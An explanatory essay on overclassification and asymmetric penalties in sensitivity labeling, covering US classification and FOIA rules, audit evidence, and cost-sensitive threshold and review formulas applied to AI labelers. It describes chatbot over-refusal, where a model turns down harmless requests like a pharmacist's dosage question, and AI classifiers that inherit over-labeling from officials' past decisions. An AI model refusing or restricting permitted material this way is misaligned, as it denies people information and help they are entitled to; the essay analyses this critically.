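# Asymmetric penalties and over-caution in AI systems that assign sensitivity labels

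## What does an AI system that assigns sensitivity labels do, and how can it go wrong?

A sensitivity label determines who may see a piece of information. Examples include "secret" on a military plan and "exempt from release" on a page in an old government file. Officials and clerks long assigned these labels by hand, but software now assigns some of them. It usually estimates how likely a text is to be sensitive and restricts the text if the estimate is high enough.

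The software can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a secret by passing sensitive information as harmless, or it can over-label information by giving it a more restrictive label than the rules call for. Over-labeling national security information is called overclassification. Institutions that keep secrets usually treat missed secrets as much worse than over-labeling, and they build or train their systems accordingly. Whether information is over-labeled depends on the rules, so the rules need explaining first. The United States publishes its rules in detail, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

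### The American rules

The main text is *Executive Order 13526* (2009), issued by President Barack Obama and kept online by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification. It sets three levels, which differ only in the harm to national security that unauthorized disclosure reasonably could be expected to cause: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official classifying the information must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the information must fall under one of eight subjects, such as military plans, intelligence sources, foreign relations or weapons of mass destruction. The order doesn't quantify "reasonably could be expected" or "serious", so two careful officials can disagree about how to classify the same page.

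Under the order, an official with significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one. Foreign government information is a partial exception, because the order presumes that its unauthorized disclosure causes damage. On paper, officials can be sanctioned both for negligently disclosing properly classified information and for negligently classifying information in violation of the order. A labeling system tuned mainly to avoid missing secrets departs from the order's rule on doubt, because it classifies or chooses the higher level when unsure.

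An original classification decision is the first to declare information secret. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with delegated authority may make this decision. Derivative classification applies an existing decision to a new document. For example, an analyst paraphrases a Secret report, or follows a classification guide (a list of which facts about a subject are secret, and at what level), and marks the new text to match. Derivative classifiers must respect the original decision, and if several sources have different end dates, they use the longest period. A mistaken original decision therefore spreads to new documents, although the order encourages people with authorized access to challenge it.

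For a machine, much derivative work is matching text against a guide, while an original decision requires predicting the damage that disclosure would cause. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that if the Pentagon's small 2026 pilot of an AI-backed classification system succeeds, the system is meant to eventually become the department's authoritative reference for all original decisions.

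Classification is also supposed to end. Officials set an end date or event when they classify information, and if they cannot set an earlier one, the default is ten years, extendable to 25. Classified records of permanent historical value then lose their classification automatically on December 31 of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agency heads can exempt specific information under nine headings, which include human intelligence sources, weapons of mass destruction, cryptologic systems, war plans still in effect and serious harm to foreign relations. The test for an exemption is stricter than the test for the original classification, because release should "clearly and demonstrably" be expected to have the stated effect. Most exempted records are released at 50 years. Because inaction at 25 years releases a record instead of keeping it closed, agencies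 have a reason to search old files in bulk for exempt passages.

A member of the public can request a mandatory declassification review of a particular classified record. If the agency denies the request and then the appeal, the requester can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, the highest body for such cases according to the National Archives' *Mandatory Declassification Review Appeals*.

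Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a category below the classified levels. The National Archives' *CUI Glossary* defines it as unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. A 2010 order created the category to replace more than 100 markings. According to the Federal Register's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016), that patchwork protected some information inadequately and also restricted sharing unnecessarily. The glossary's definition of misuse can cover putting the CUI mark on information that does not qualify, so over-labeling can break the rules here too. In a September 2 notice, ISOO (2026) reminded agencies that they must have a process for resolving challenges to CUI status.

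Both sets of rules still apply when the information is entered into an AI system. In a March 30 notice, ISOO (2026) prohibited agency staff from entering classified information or CUI into any AI system connected to the internet or to environments without the proper approval. A labeler has to read the information to label it, so it has to run inside the protected network.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) starts from the opposite presumption. Any person may ask for a federal record, and the agency has to release it unless an exemption applies. There are nine, which DOI OIG's *FOIA Exemptions and Exclusions*, a guide from the Interior Department's inspector general, sets out in plain language:

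1. classified information;
2. internal personnel rules;
3. information that another federal law protects;
4. trade secrets and confidential business information;
5. privileged communications within or between agencies, such as legal advice;
6. personnel, medical and similar files, where release would clearly invade privacy;
7. law enforcement records, where release would do one of six listed harms;
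8. reports on the supervision of banks and other financial institutions;
9. geological data about wells.

Two further provisions of the statute, which is published on the government site govinfo, limit what an agency may withhold. An agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if the law forbids disclosure. It must also release whatever parts of a record it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so it often has to decide paragraph by paragraph or sentence by sentence. Software that finds one exempt paragraph in a ten-page memo and withholds all ten pages has over-labeled, even though it was right about the paragraph.

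### Three kinds of labeler

Some systems mark or review government documents. In *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2019) point out that at least ninety countries have freedom of information laws, and that email and other digital files have made page-by-page human review impractical. In the process they describe, a classifier (a program that learns from examples to sort items into groups) scores documents in batches. A human reviewer reads each document in the batch and records whether it is sensitive and, if so, which sensitivities apply, which passages they cover, and why. These judgments become new training examples for the classifier. A classifier can also learn from an archive of old decisions, without a reviewer in the loop. In 2019, McDonald and colleagues did not expect software to replace human review completely for the foreseeable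 future.

Other systems label a company's files. Sensitivity labels in Microsoft's office software can encrypt a file and add visible markings, so applying a label can itself restrict access. An administrator can have the software apply a label when it detects certain kinds of content, or when a trained Microsoft classifier recognizes the type of document. Microsoft's *Automatically label sensitive assets* advises that labeling on the user's own machine "can be more aggressive", acting on low-confidence matches, because the user can override the label. Labeling that runs on the server without the user generally requires higher certainty. Microsoft thus treats a wrong restriction as a harm, and takes more care to avoid it where nobody would notice the mistake.

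The remaining kind of system decides whether a chatbot may answer a request. Its label, answer or block, is often invisible. A developer can put a separate classifier in front of the language model to score each request, train the model itself to refuse, or do both. Here, the equivalent of a missed secret is a dangerous answer, such as working instructions for a weapon. Over-labeling becomes over-refusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A pharmacist who asks what dose of a common painkiller is fatal probably wants to keep patients below it, but a poisoner could ask in mostly the same words. Most of these decisions have no equivalent of the executive order's damage test and depend instead on the developer's own policy, which the developer can change.

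### One document, from text to restriction

A hypothetical diplomatic cable from March 2001 is classified Confidential and due for automatic declassification on December 31, 2026. Most of it describes a trade fair, but one paragraph names a local official who spoke on condition that nobody would learn of it.

The software first extracts the text and turns it into numbers. In a linear model, the type McDonald and colleagues have concentrated on, each term has a weight the model learned from past decisions. The model adds up the weights of the terms in the cable to get a score, and a reviewer can see which terms raised it. More complex models may catch things that a sum of word weights misses, but their scores are harder to trace to specific words in the text.

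Suppose the cable's score, the estimated probability that it is sensitive, is 0.30. The system applies the restrictive label if the score is at or above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.20, the system labels the cable "exempt" in the file's record. The archive's access controls read that label and keep the cable closed to the public. Some systems also have an undecided band, a range of scores for which they pass the item to a person instead of deciding. If 0.30 falls inside that band, a reviewer opens the cable, blacks out one paragraph and releases the part about the trade fair.

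Caution can enter this process through the threshold or through the scores, and the two are easy to confuse from outside. An agency can lower the threshold from 0.20 to 0.05, and anyone with access to the settings can see and dispute the number. Training can also inflate the scores, so that documents with a 10% chance of being sensitive score 0.30. The system then restricts all of them, even though the threshold of 0.20 still looks moderate.

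A system that reads one document at a time will also tend to miss secrets that emerge only when documents are combined. Under the 2009 order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a secret association that none of them reveals alone. Josh Wallin, a defense researcher at the Center for a New American Security, raised the same worry with Lawrence about adversaries who piece together declassified fragments. This risk is a fair reason for some caution beyond what a single page would suggest, but it does not establish how much.

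### Counting the errors

Suppose 200 of 10,000 documents (2%) are sensitive, and a system restricts 1,000 of the 10,000. Each document falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is sensitive and whether the system restricts it. The numbers are made up, but the low share of sensitive documents matters because it means that at least 800 of the restricted documents are not sensitive.

| | System restricts | System leaves open |
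|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive** | Correct restriction: 180 | Missed secret: 20 |
| **Not sensitive** | Over-labeling: 820 | Correct release: 8,980 |

Recall is the share of sensitive items that get the label. In the top row, that is 180 out of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of labeled items that are sensitive. In the left column, that is 180 out of 1,000, or 18%. A system can always reach perfect recall by restricting everything, but its precision here would then fall to 2%.

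Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here. This system gets 9,160 decisions right and is 91.6% accurate, while a system that labels nothing is 98% accurate even though it misses every secret. When few items are sensitive, accuracy mostly measures how often a system leaves items unlabeled, so a system that labels nothing can score higher than one that finds most of the secrets.

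To fill in the table, evaluators need to know which documents are really sensitive. In practice, they rely on reference labels, the past human decisions used to train and score the classifier. If the officials who made those decisions overclassified, the classifier learns to do the same, and evaluators then count its errors as correct. Some of the 180 "correct restrictions" may therefore be over-labeling that the table cannot show. Evaluators can also count a correct restriction as an error when the classifier catches something a reviewer overlooked. Reference labels also become outdated. McDonald and colleagues give the example of Brexit, which could make old remarks about European partners more sensitive than they were before the negotiations. They also warn that a classifier can learn to associate an ethnic or social group with danger, and so restrict a disproportionate share of the records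 about that group.

Wallin told Lawrence that under-classified information can expose a military capability or plan, while over-classified information may never reach the allies who need it. How to weigh these errors depends on the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a missed secret is considered to be than one over-labeled item.

Suppose the office in the example lowers its threshold, and the system now restricts 3,000 documents and catches 196 of the 200 secrets. Recall rises to 98% and precision drops to about 6.5%. The system catches 16 more secrets but also restricts 1,984 more harmless documents, or 124 for each additional secret. The change is worthwhile if the office considers a missed secret 500 times worse than an over-labeled document, but not if it considers it only 50 times worse. The counts are the same in both cases, so low precision alone isn't enough to conclude that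 a system is too cautious. A great deal of over-labeling can be justified if missing a secret is much worse than over-labeling a document.

But the same low precision could have come from inflated scores, or from a threshold that nobody checked against how much worse a missed label is than an unnecessary one. In either case, the high stakes would only be an excuse for the over-labeling. When is heavy labeling a sensible response to unequal stakes rather than an error?

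## Why do officials overclassify, and how good is the evidence?

AI classifiers now learn from labels assigned by officials, who worked under unequal penalties for decades before any software did. The usual explanation for overclassification is that officials can get into serious trouble for missing a secret but almost never do for over-labeling. Government committees were already giving this explanation in the 1950s. It is plausible, but most of the support for it is testimony, and several other causes would produce the same labels.

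### The argument from penalties

*Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (Goitein and Shapiro, 2011) gives the fullest version of the argument. It is a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University that argues for less government secrecy. If an official isn't sure whether a paragraph is secret, leaves it unmarked and it turns out to matter, she may face criminal, civil or administrative sanctions, as well as public blame. If she marks it and it was harmless, the harm falls on other people, such as an analyst at another agency who may never see it or a historian who may wait decades for it. Goitein and Shapiro argue that these harms are certain but so widely spread that nobody is likely to trace them to one official. She therefore classifies when in doubt, although the 2009 order requires the opposite.

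The rules also penalize overclassification, and the penalties have expanded over time. President Nixon's 1972 order allowed a reprimand for repeated abuse of classification. President Carter's 1978 order allowed agencies to remove officials who overclassified knowingly and willfully, and the current order extends the sanctions to negligence. Yet Goitein and Shapiro (2011) write that no classifier appears ever to have lost a job, or the authority to classify, for overclassifying. Goitein (2023) repeated the point in *Modernizing the Government's Classification System*, her testimony to a Senate committee. The testimony adds little independent evidence, because parts of it come from the 2011 report and both documents rely on the same older committees and officials.

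Agencies would struggle to punish over-labeling because they seldom look for it. The order requires them to inspect their own classified documents. According to Goitein and Shapiro, when ISOO visited 18 agencies in fiscal 2005, seven had no self-inspection program and another seven had programs that did not review classified documents. In fiscal 2017, almost a quarter of the relevant agencies still reviewed no documents.

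Colleagues with access to the documents rarely complain either. In fiscal 2010 they brought 722 formal challenges, while officials made nearly 77 million classification decisions. Goitein and Shapiro calculate that if only 10% of those decisions were wrong, colleagues challenged about one in ten thousand of the wrong ones. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because most decisions copy an earlier one and a single successful challenge could correct many copies. But the gap is so large that some of it would surely remain after accounting for the copies.

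The argument is much older than the Brennan Center's report. In 1956 a Defense Department committee under Charles Coolidge found that superiors might severely criticize a subordinate for releasing sensitive information but rarely did so for over-protecting it. Two years later a House subcommittee under John Moss found that defense officials faced "stern punishment" for failing to use a secrecy stamp and none for abusing it.

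In The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification*, a former intelligence officer recalls disciplining service members who mishandled classified documents, even by accident, but never anyone who overclassified them. The officer also remembers maps of Baghdad on which the route names were technically classified, including "Route Irish", which every journalist and Iraqi knew as the deadliest road in the city.

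Penalties for disclosure can be harsh. In 2024 a federal judge sentenced Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, to 15 years in prison for leaking military documents about the war in Ukraine. A more recent case is harder to interpret. On August 7, 2026, the Pentagon revoked former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall's eligibility for classified information and barred him from any sensitive position, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Pentagon revokes former Air Force secretary's access to classified information* (2026). The Pentagon alleged that he had given the media sensitive information about the capabilities of Air Force One, a jet that Qatar had given to the United States. *The New York Times* had quoted Kendall as saying that there had not been enough time for all the normal modifications.

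Kendall denies disclosing classified information. Three days later, he said he would sue and accused the administration of a history of retaliating against critics by revoking their clearances, according to *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration to restore his security clearance* (Associated Press, 2026). President Trump had revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials in August 2025, some of whom had worked on matters that angered him. The Kendall case is therefore poor evidence of a neutral penalty for revealing secrets. It could still make other officials more cautious, especially if they can't tell which remarks will lead to the loss of their access.

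But neither Teixeira nor Kendall got into trouble for putting too low a label on a document. Teixeira leaked documents that already had labels, and the dispute about Kendall is over what he told reporters. The officer in *The Bulwark* punished mishandling, which also happens after labeling. Coolidge and Moss did describe penalties for the labeling decision itself, but they were describing the 1950s. So there is good evidence that officials can be punished severely for disclosing secrets, but much less that they are punished severely for under-labeling, which is what the argument depends on. Nervous officials may not draw this distinction, though.

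### Other reasons to classify

Goitein lists eight incentives to overclassify. Formal penalties come last, although elsewhere in the testimony she singles them out as perhaps the most notable. She also blames the wide discretion the rules give officials.

Officials overclassify partly because it can take less work. To decide that a document is not secret, an official has to read it carefully and imagine what an adversary could do with it. Classifying it can take a few clicks, and the menus on some classified computer systems include a default level. Former officials from the office of the Secretary of Defense admitted to the Project on National Security Reform that, under heavy time pressure, they had classified virtually everything they wrote before a decision. The project was an outside group that studied the national security system at Congress's instruction.

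Officials also have to work from unclear guidance. In fiscal 2017 agencies had more than 2,000 classification guides, many of them hundreds of pages long. One State Department guide covered disputes in which the United States had been, or might again be, an intermediary. Staff were to classify information whose release might "inflame emotions", among other effects. That could cover almost anything about a dispute that people care about. In practice, officials who follow such a guide are making a new classification decision, although they are supposedly carrying forward somebody else's.

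Officials can carry classification habits from one agency to another. The Justice Department's inspector general found that an FBI official had classified a terrorist watch list that should have been public. According to Courthouse News, the official said he was following the practice of another intelligence agency where he had worked.

Officials can also have reasons to classify that are unrelated to doubt about the harm. One is status. A general told an expert on government secrecy that he read only documents marked Top Secret, which gives anyone writing for him a reason to use that marking. Another is rivalry between agencies. Former intelligence officers told *The Washington Post* that the CIA had moved some of its most sensitive information to a higher classification level so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center could not see it.

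Another motive is avoiding embarrassment. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official told staff to withhold documents about radiation experiments on people if the documents might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits, and to classify such work as secret. The current order prohibits classifying information to hide wrongdoing or prevent embarrassment. But Goitein and Shapiro point out that this rule depends on the classifier's intent, and an official can nearly always think of some possible harm to national security.

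These causes should lead to overclassification in different documents. An official who is afraid or in a hurry will overclassify mainly when she is unsure, whereas one who is hiding a scandal may know that the information is harmless to the country. Equal penalties for over- and underclassification would probably reduce overclassification caused by doubt, but they would deter officials from hiding scandals only if someone could prove that was what they were doing.

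### Which causes a machine could inherit

Most of these causes can also lead an AI system to overclassify, even though it has no career to protect or rival agency to shut out. They do not all arise in the same way.

The penalty transfers directly to AI systems, because developers can write it in as a cost ratio or express it through the threshold. Vague guidance does too. Software that applies the State Department's rule about inflamed emotions will apply it to every document it reads, including those where a sensible official would have ignored it. Habit enters through the reference labels. Time pressure is the cause a machine could most plausibly escape, since software can read a whole archive without tiring, but the reference labels include some that officials assigned in a hurry.

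Officials' concerns about status, turf and embarrassment can affect a classifier only through the old stamps in its training data. If officials at an agency spent years marking accident reports Secret to avoid lawsuits, a classifier trained on the archive would learn that words like "injury" and "compensation" predict a Secret stamp. It would then give a high score to a new accident report from an office with nothing to hide, even if nobody who built or ran the classifier had a bad motive.

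If an excessive cost ratio causes the over-labeling, the agency can change the ratio. But if the cause is in the reference labels, a new ratio will not correct the accident report's inflated score. It will only move the threshold for every document, including real secrets. The agency would have to pay people to reread old documents and correct their labels.

### Estimates and counts

Many estimates of how much classified information officials should have left open fall between 50% and 90%. These estimates are opinions, even if they come from people who knew the system well.

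Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of President Reagan's National Security Council, estimated that only 10% of classification legitimately protected secrets and that as much as 90% protected bureaucratic turf. His estimate, one of the highest in the debate, therefore supports a rival explanation to the penalty argument. In 1970, a Defense Department task force said the government could profitably cut the amount of classified information by "perhaps as much as" 90%, but it was writing only about scientific and technical information.

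The 50% figure comes from Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department official who testified to Congress in 2004. Her estimate included information classified at too high a level, such as Top Secret instead of Secret, according to *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Moving a document from Top Secret to Secret may help colleagues, but the public still cannot read it, so Haave's estimate does not mean that half of all classified material could be public.

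Much of this debate still relies on testimony. In September 2026, Lauren Harper called overclassification "rampant" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, and linked to testimony from a 2023 Senate hearing as her source.

Examples of overclassification are easier to find than estimates of how often it happens. The Navy kept a report on shark attacks classified until 1958, although the report included an article from a 1916 museum quarterly. An American diplomat's 2006 cable from Russia included a Confidential paragraph on how families in Dagestan celebrate weddings. These cases show that officials sometimes overclassify, but not how often, because critics chose them for their absurdity.

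Declassification figures are only indirect evidence of overclassification. When someone asks an agency to review a particular record, the agency releases at least some of it 92% of the time, according to Goitein and Shapiro's report. Goitein puts the figure at around 99% for 2021. But requesters choose the records, and the figures include cases where the agency releases only one paragraph. Information can also become less sensitive over time, so a release today doesn't prove that the official was wrong to classify it years ago.

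Agencies reviewing older records released a much smaller share, declassifying between 41% and 55% of what they reviewed each year from 2010 to 2017. The rest was not necessarily sensitive, because reviewers often stop at the first exempt word and keep the entire document closed. The share of the same archive that appears releasable can therefore range from about half to almost all, depending on who picks the documents and what counts as a release.

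The number of classification decisions is also a poor guide to overclassification, because it doesn't show how many of the decisions were mistaken. The last government-wide counts are for fiscal 2017, when agencies reported more than 50,000 original decisions and nearly 50 million derivative ones. That is roughly a thousand derivative decisions for each original one, which gives some idea of how far a mistake can spread.

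The counts are also rough. Agencies typically counted their decisions for eight weeks of the year and scaled up. When GAO examined the Defense Department's method, it found that some offices included emails and others did not. The National Security Agency's estimate fell from 12.5 million decisions in fiscal 2002 to seven decisions in fiscal 2003, and its officials said they had stopped counting emails. The Navy surveyed different commands at different times of the year and multiplied each count by 429 to cover the units it had left out. The drop in the government-wide total from nearly 77 million in fiscal 2010 to nearly 50 million in fiscal 2017 might reflect less classification or just a change in how agencies counted.

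### Audits that reread the documents

To estimate an error rate, somebody has to reread a sample of documents and judge whether the labels are right. GAO auditors did this for the Defense Department. They read 111 recently classified documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense and questioned the classification of 29 (26%). In 16 instances, they doubted that all the marked information met the criteria for classification. In 10, they found similar information marked differently within the same document, and in 5, the stated reason for classification did not seem to fit the content.

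The auditors then asked the offices to respond. Three offices responded about 17 of the 29 documents, and the other two never responded about the remaining 12. In 13 of the 17, GAO had questioned whether all of the information marked Confidential or Secret needed classification. The responding offices agreed that the information in five of those 13 was unclassified and that a sixth document should drop from Secret to Confidential. They gave no opinion on three.

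The offices confirmed overclassification in six of the 111 documents, or about 5%, while GAO had doubts about 26%. The true rate for the sample could be anywhere in that range, or outside it, since the auditors may have missed some errors. The rate for the whole department could be very different. Nobody knew how many classified documents the department had, so GAO did not try to draw a random sample and warned against generalizing from these 111 documents.

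GAO also found at least one marking error in 93 of the 111 documents, or 84%. These errors included missing sources, wrong declassification instructions and unmarked paragraphs. A document can have several such errors and still be correctly classified as Secret.

The same caution applies to the ISOO reviews that Goitein and Shapiro cite. In fiscal 2009, ISOO reviewed documents from 15 agencies, and three-quarters of the agencies had discrepancies in more than half of their documents. Several had error rates above 90%. But the errors that Goitein and Shapiro describe from other years are mostly procedural, such as a missing line for the name of the person who classified the document. The 90% figure shouldn't be read as a rate of overclassification, even though it seems to match McDaniel's guess. Marking errors still matter for software, because a classifier trained on documents without paragraph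 markings can't learn which paragraph made the whole document secret.

On the same day in 2006, GAO published a second report titled *Managing Sensitive Information*, this one about the Energy Department, which holds most of the government's information about nuclear weapons. It describes 34 inspections by the department's own classification office between 2000 and 2005. The inspectors reviewed 12,170 documents and found 20 misclassified, or 0.16%. They found no errors at 25 of the 34 sites. GAO credited systematic training, detailed guides and regular oversight.

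The Defense figure of 26% counts doubts raised by outsiders, while the Energy figure counts errors that the department's own experts accepted, so the gap almost certainly doesn't mean that the Energy Department was 160 times as accurate as the Defense Department. GAO did not reread the Energy documents because it lacked the technical expertise. At some sites, the inspectors selected from documents that local officials had chosen. The inspectors were also checking compliance with the department's own rules, so a document that followed a guide calling for too much secrecy would have passed.

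Even so, the Energy result suggests that overclassification is not inevitable where secrets are dangerous. If the department's low error rate is even roughly right, clear guides and regular checks can keep over-labeling down for nuclear weapons secrets, which are among the most dangerous to miss. An independent team could have tested that rate by reading a random sample of documents.

Congress sought more evidence in 2010 through the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which required inspectors general to evaluate their agencies by September 2013. The Justice Department's inspector general had to assess whether the department was following its classification rules and which practices might be causing persistent misclassification. According to Courthouse News, he found no signs of "widespread misclassification", though he did find cases like the watch list.

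The Defense Department's counterpart was the DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013). The Federation of American Scientists sharply criticized it in *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*, calling it superficial and saying that it dealt mainly with how officials classify rather than what they classify. The Federation also pointed out that inspectors general had no generally accepted definition of overclassification, which makes an error rate hard to produce. The Inspector General's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2016) looked at what had happened to the recommendations the department had agreed to.

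### Do penalties cause it?

The audits suggest that overclassification is real, but its extent remains very uncertain. They provide even less evidence about the effect of penalties, because none of them changed the penalty for some officials but not others.

An indirect way to test whether fear of missing a secret drives overclassification is to check whether officials overclassify more often than they leave secrets unclassified. Fear should produce that imbalance, while confusion about classification guides alone should produce errors in both directions. GAO's Defense audit can't test this because all 111 documents were classified, so none could be a secret that officials had failed to classify.

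The Energy inspections are more useful here because they covered both classified and unclassified documents. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2005, inspectors found four errors among 314 classified documents, including both overclassification and underclassification. Among 135 new unclassified documents they found one error, a document in the technical library that contained classified information about nuclear weapons. The error rates are about 1.3% and 0.7%, but with only five errors in total, the difference means very little. At Sandia National Laboratories the same year, inspectors found classified information in two of more than 170 unclassified documents. Officials do miss secrets despite the penalties, but under the penalty argument missed secrets should only be rarer than over-labeling, so some are still expected.

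Even if punishment is unlikely, officials have a reason to overclassify as long as they expect more trouble from a missed secret than from an over-labeled one, and the expected trouble from over-labeling seems to be close to zero. Officials may have less to fear than the prison sentences suggest, since leakers may often go unpunished. For example, after *The New York Times* reported on the security of the new Air Force One, the Justice Department subpoenaed its reporters to make them reveal their sources. A judge criticized the department's legal work, and it withdrew the subpoenas.

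The history of sanctions doesn't settle the matter either. Presidents kept strengthening the written penalties for overclassification, but complaints about it continued. That could be because officials don't respond to penalties, or because nobody enforced these.

The closest evidence on what happens when real incentives change is an officer's anecdote in The Bulwark. In the officer's last year in Afghanistan, the officer's agency rated deployed staff on their ability to write reports at the lowest possible classification level, so that allies could read them. The officer deliberately wrote reports that way and called the rating "the perfect incentive". This is one person's memory, with no comparison group, and the officer also wanted to help the allies. It still suggests that officials can choose lower classification levels when their own evaluations depend on it.

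A proper test would give similar officials the same documents and guides, vary the penalties at random, and have independent experts judge the labels. Goitein and Shapiro proposed trying their reforms in one or two agencies first. That trial could have supplied part of this evidence if the agencies had kept a comparison group.

Even if penalties were the main cause of overclassification, some caution would still be justified because releasing a real secret can endanger lives, as Goitein accepts. But officials' fear of punishment, even if reasonable for them, is the wrong basis for deciding how heavily an AI system weighs each kind of error. Those weights should depend on the harm to everyone affected, including people who never receive information they needed, rather than on who gets blamed.

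## How much over-labeling does an unequal penalty justify?

Once an agency has decided how much worse a missed secret is than an over-labeled document, counting the harm to everyone, it can calculate its threshold. The standard rule, given in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), is to make the decision with the lower expected harm, which is the harm from the possible mistake multiplied by its probability.

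### The formula

Let p be the probability that a document is sensitive, C_over the cost of over-labeling a harmless document, and C_miss the cost of missing a secret. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Labeling the document is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. Leaving the document open has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The system should therefore apply the label when

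(1 − p) × C_over ≤ p × C_miss.

Solving for p gives p ≥ t, where the threshold t is

t = C_over / (C_over + C_miss).

Only the ratio of the two penalties affects t, so doubling both changes nothing. If the penalties are equal, t is 0.5, and the system should label any document that is at least 50% likely to be sensitive. If missing a sensitive document is 49 times as bad as labeling a harmless one, t is 1/50, or 0.02, and the system should label even a document that is 97% likely to be harmless. In Elkan's commercial example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, because the bank bears the loss if the payment is fraudulent.

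The formula also explains Microsoft's advice to label more aggressively where users can override the label. An unnecessary label does little harm if someone can remove it with a click, so the threshold for applying one should be lower. The formula also applies to a chatbot whose reward function penalizes a dangerous answer 49 times as heavily as a needless refusal.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 documents, a classifier with accurate probabilities gives 8,000 documents a 0.005 probability of being sensitive, 1,500 a probability of 0.05, and 500 a probability of 0.6. The three groups contain 40, 75 and 300 sensitive documents, or 415 in total. In the table, the penalty for each over-labeled document is 1.

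| Cost ratio | Threshold | Labeled | Wrongly labeled | Missed secrets | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 500 | 200 | 115 | 315 |
| 49 to 1 | 0.02 | 2,000 | 1,625 | 40 | 3,585 |
| 999 to 1 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 9,585 | 0 | 9,585 |

At 49 to 1, 81% of the labels are wrong, but no other threshold gives a lower total penalty. Labeling only the top 500 documents would produce 200 over-labels and miss 115 secrets, for a total penalty of 200 + 115 × 49, or 5,835. Labeling everything would bring the total to 9,585. At 999 to 1, labeling everything becomes the choice with the lowest penalty, because leaving the bottom group unlabeled would avoid 7,960 over-labels but miss 40 secrets, which would add 39,960.

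The agency doesn't need to know the ratio exactly. The middle group has 19 harmless documents for every sensitive one, and the bottom group has 199, so any ratio between 19 and 199 produces the same labels. Officials who disagree about whether a missed secret is 30 or 150 times as bad as an unnecessary label would still label the same documents. Above 199, over-labeling jumps from 1,625 documents to 9,585. Real scores are more spread out than these three groups, so the change would usually be more gradual.

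A better classifier reduces over-labeling even at the same penalty ratio. Suppose a new one splits the middle group into 1,000 documents with a 0.01 probability of being secret and 500 with a probability of 0.13. The group still contains 75 secrets. At 49 to 1, the system now leaves the 1,000 open, and the number of over-labeled documents falls from 1,625 to 635. The system misses 10 more secrets, but the expected penalty falls from 3,585 to 3,085 because it avoids 99 over-labels for each additional miss, and a miss counts only 49 times as much as an over-label.

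Both kinds of error can fall together if the classifier also improves on the bottom group. Suppose it can pick out 500 documents there that contain 25 of the group's 40 secrets. The system would then label 1,500 documents, 1,110 of them wrongly, and miss only 25 secrets. Some of the over-labeling that people attribute to caution happens because the classifier can't distinguish secret documents from the rest.

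### Probability of what?

These results depend on what p measures. Because the 2009 order requires only that damage could reasonably be expected, an official can be certain that a document qualifies while thinking damage is fairly unlikely. A classifier trained on such decisions estimates the chance that the document qualifies, not the chance that releasing it would do harm.

An agency can easily count the same risk twice here. Suppose one in ten qualifying documents would do damage if released, and that damage would be 490 times as bad as an over-label. Missing a qualifying document is then, on average, 49 times as bad as an over-label, and the agency should label 2,000 of the 10,000 documents. If it sets C_miss to 490 instead of 49, it will label all 10,000.

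The 2009 order also poses a legal problem, because it bars officials from classifying information when they have significant doubt about the need to. At 49 to 1, the system labels 1,500 documents that are each 95% likely to be harmless, and surely anyone would have significant doubt about those. An agency bound by the order shouldn't let such a system make final original classification decisions, even if the ratio reflects the real stakes. It could still use the ratio to decide which documents a person should read.

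### Sending doubtful documents to a person

A labeling system can abstain by sending a document to a human reviewer, but this carries its own penalty. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, C. K. Chow introduced the penalty-based version of this choice in 1970. Chow's rule, usually called the reject option, is to abstain when the expected penalty for deciding is higher than the penalty for abstaining.

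Let R be the price of one review, and assume at first that reviewers are always right. Review is cheaper than leaving the document open when R < p × C_miss, which means that p is above R / C_miss. It is cheaper than labeling the document when R < (1 − p) × C_over, which means that p is below 1 − R / C_over. The undecided band lies between these two thresholds:

R / C_miss < p < 1 − R / C_over.

If both errors carry a penalty of 1, the range of p that goes to review is symmetrical around 0.5. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a review penalty of 0.2, where the system decides for itself only if p is below 0.2 or above 0.8. A larger penalty for misses moves the lower threshold toward zero. With C_over at 1, C_miss at 49 and R at 0.5, the review range runs from about 0.01 to 0.5.

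In the worked example, the middle 1,500 documents fall into that band. The system leaves the bottom group open and labels the top group, while people read the middle group and find its 75 secrets. Wrong labels fall from 1,625 to 200, missed secrets stay at 40, and the expected loss drops from 3,585 to 2,910, which includes 750 for the reviews.

Review is worthwhile only if its cost, R, is below C_over × C_miss / (C_over + C_miss), which is 0.98 in this example. At that cost the two thresholds are equal and the band disappears. However harmful a missed secret would be, an agency should never pay more for a review than the cost of over-labeling a document, because it could just label the document. An agency that assigns almost no cost to over-labeling will therefore conclude that reviewers aren't worth paying for, though the same reviewers become worthwhile if it counts more of that cost.

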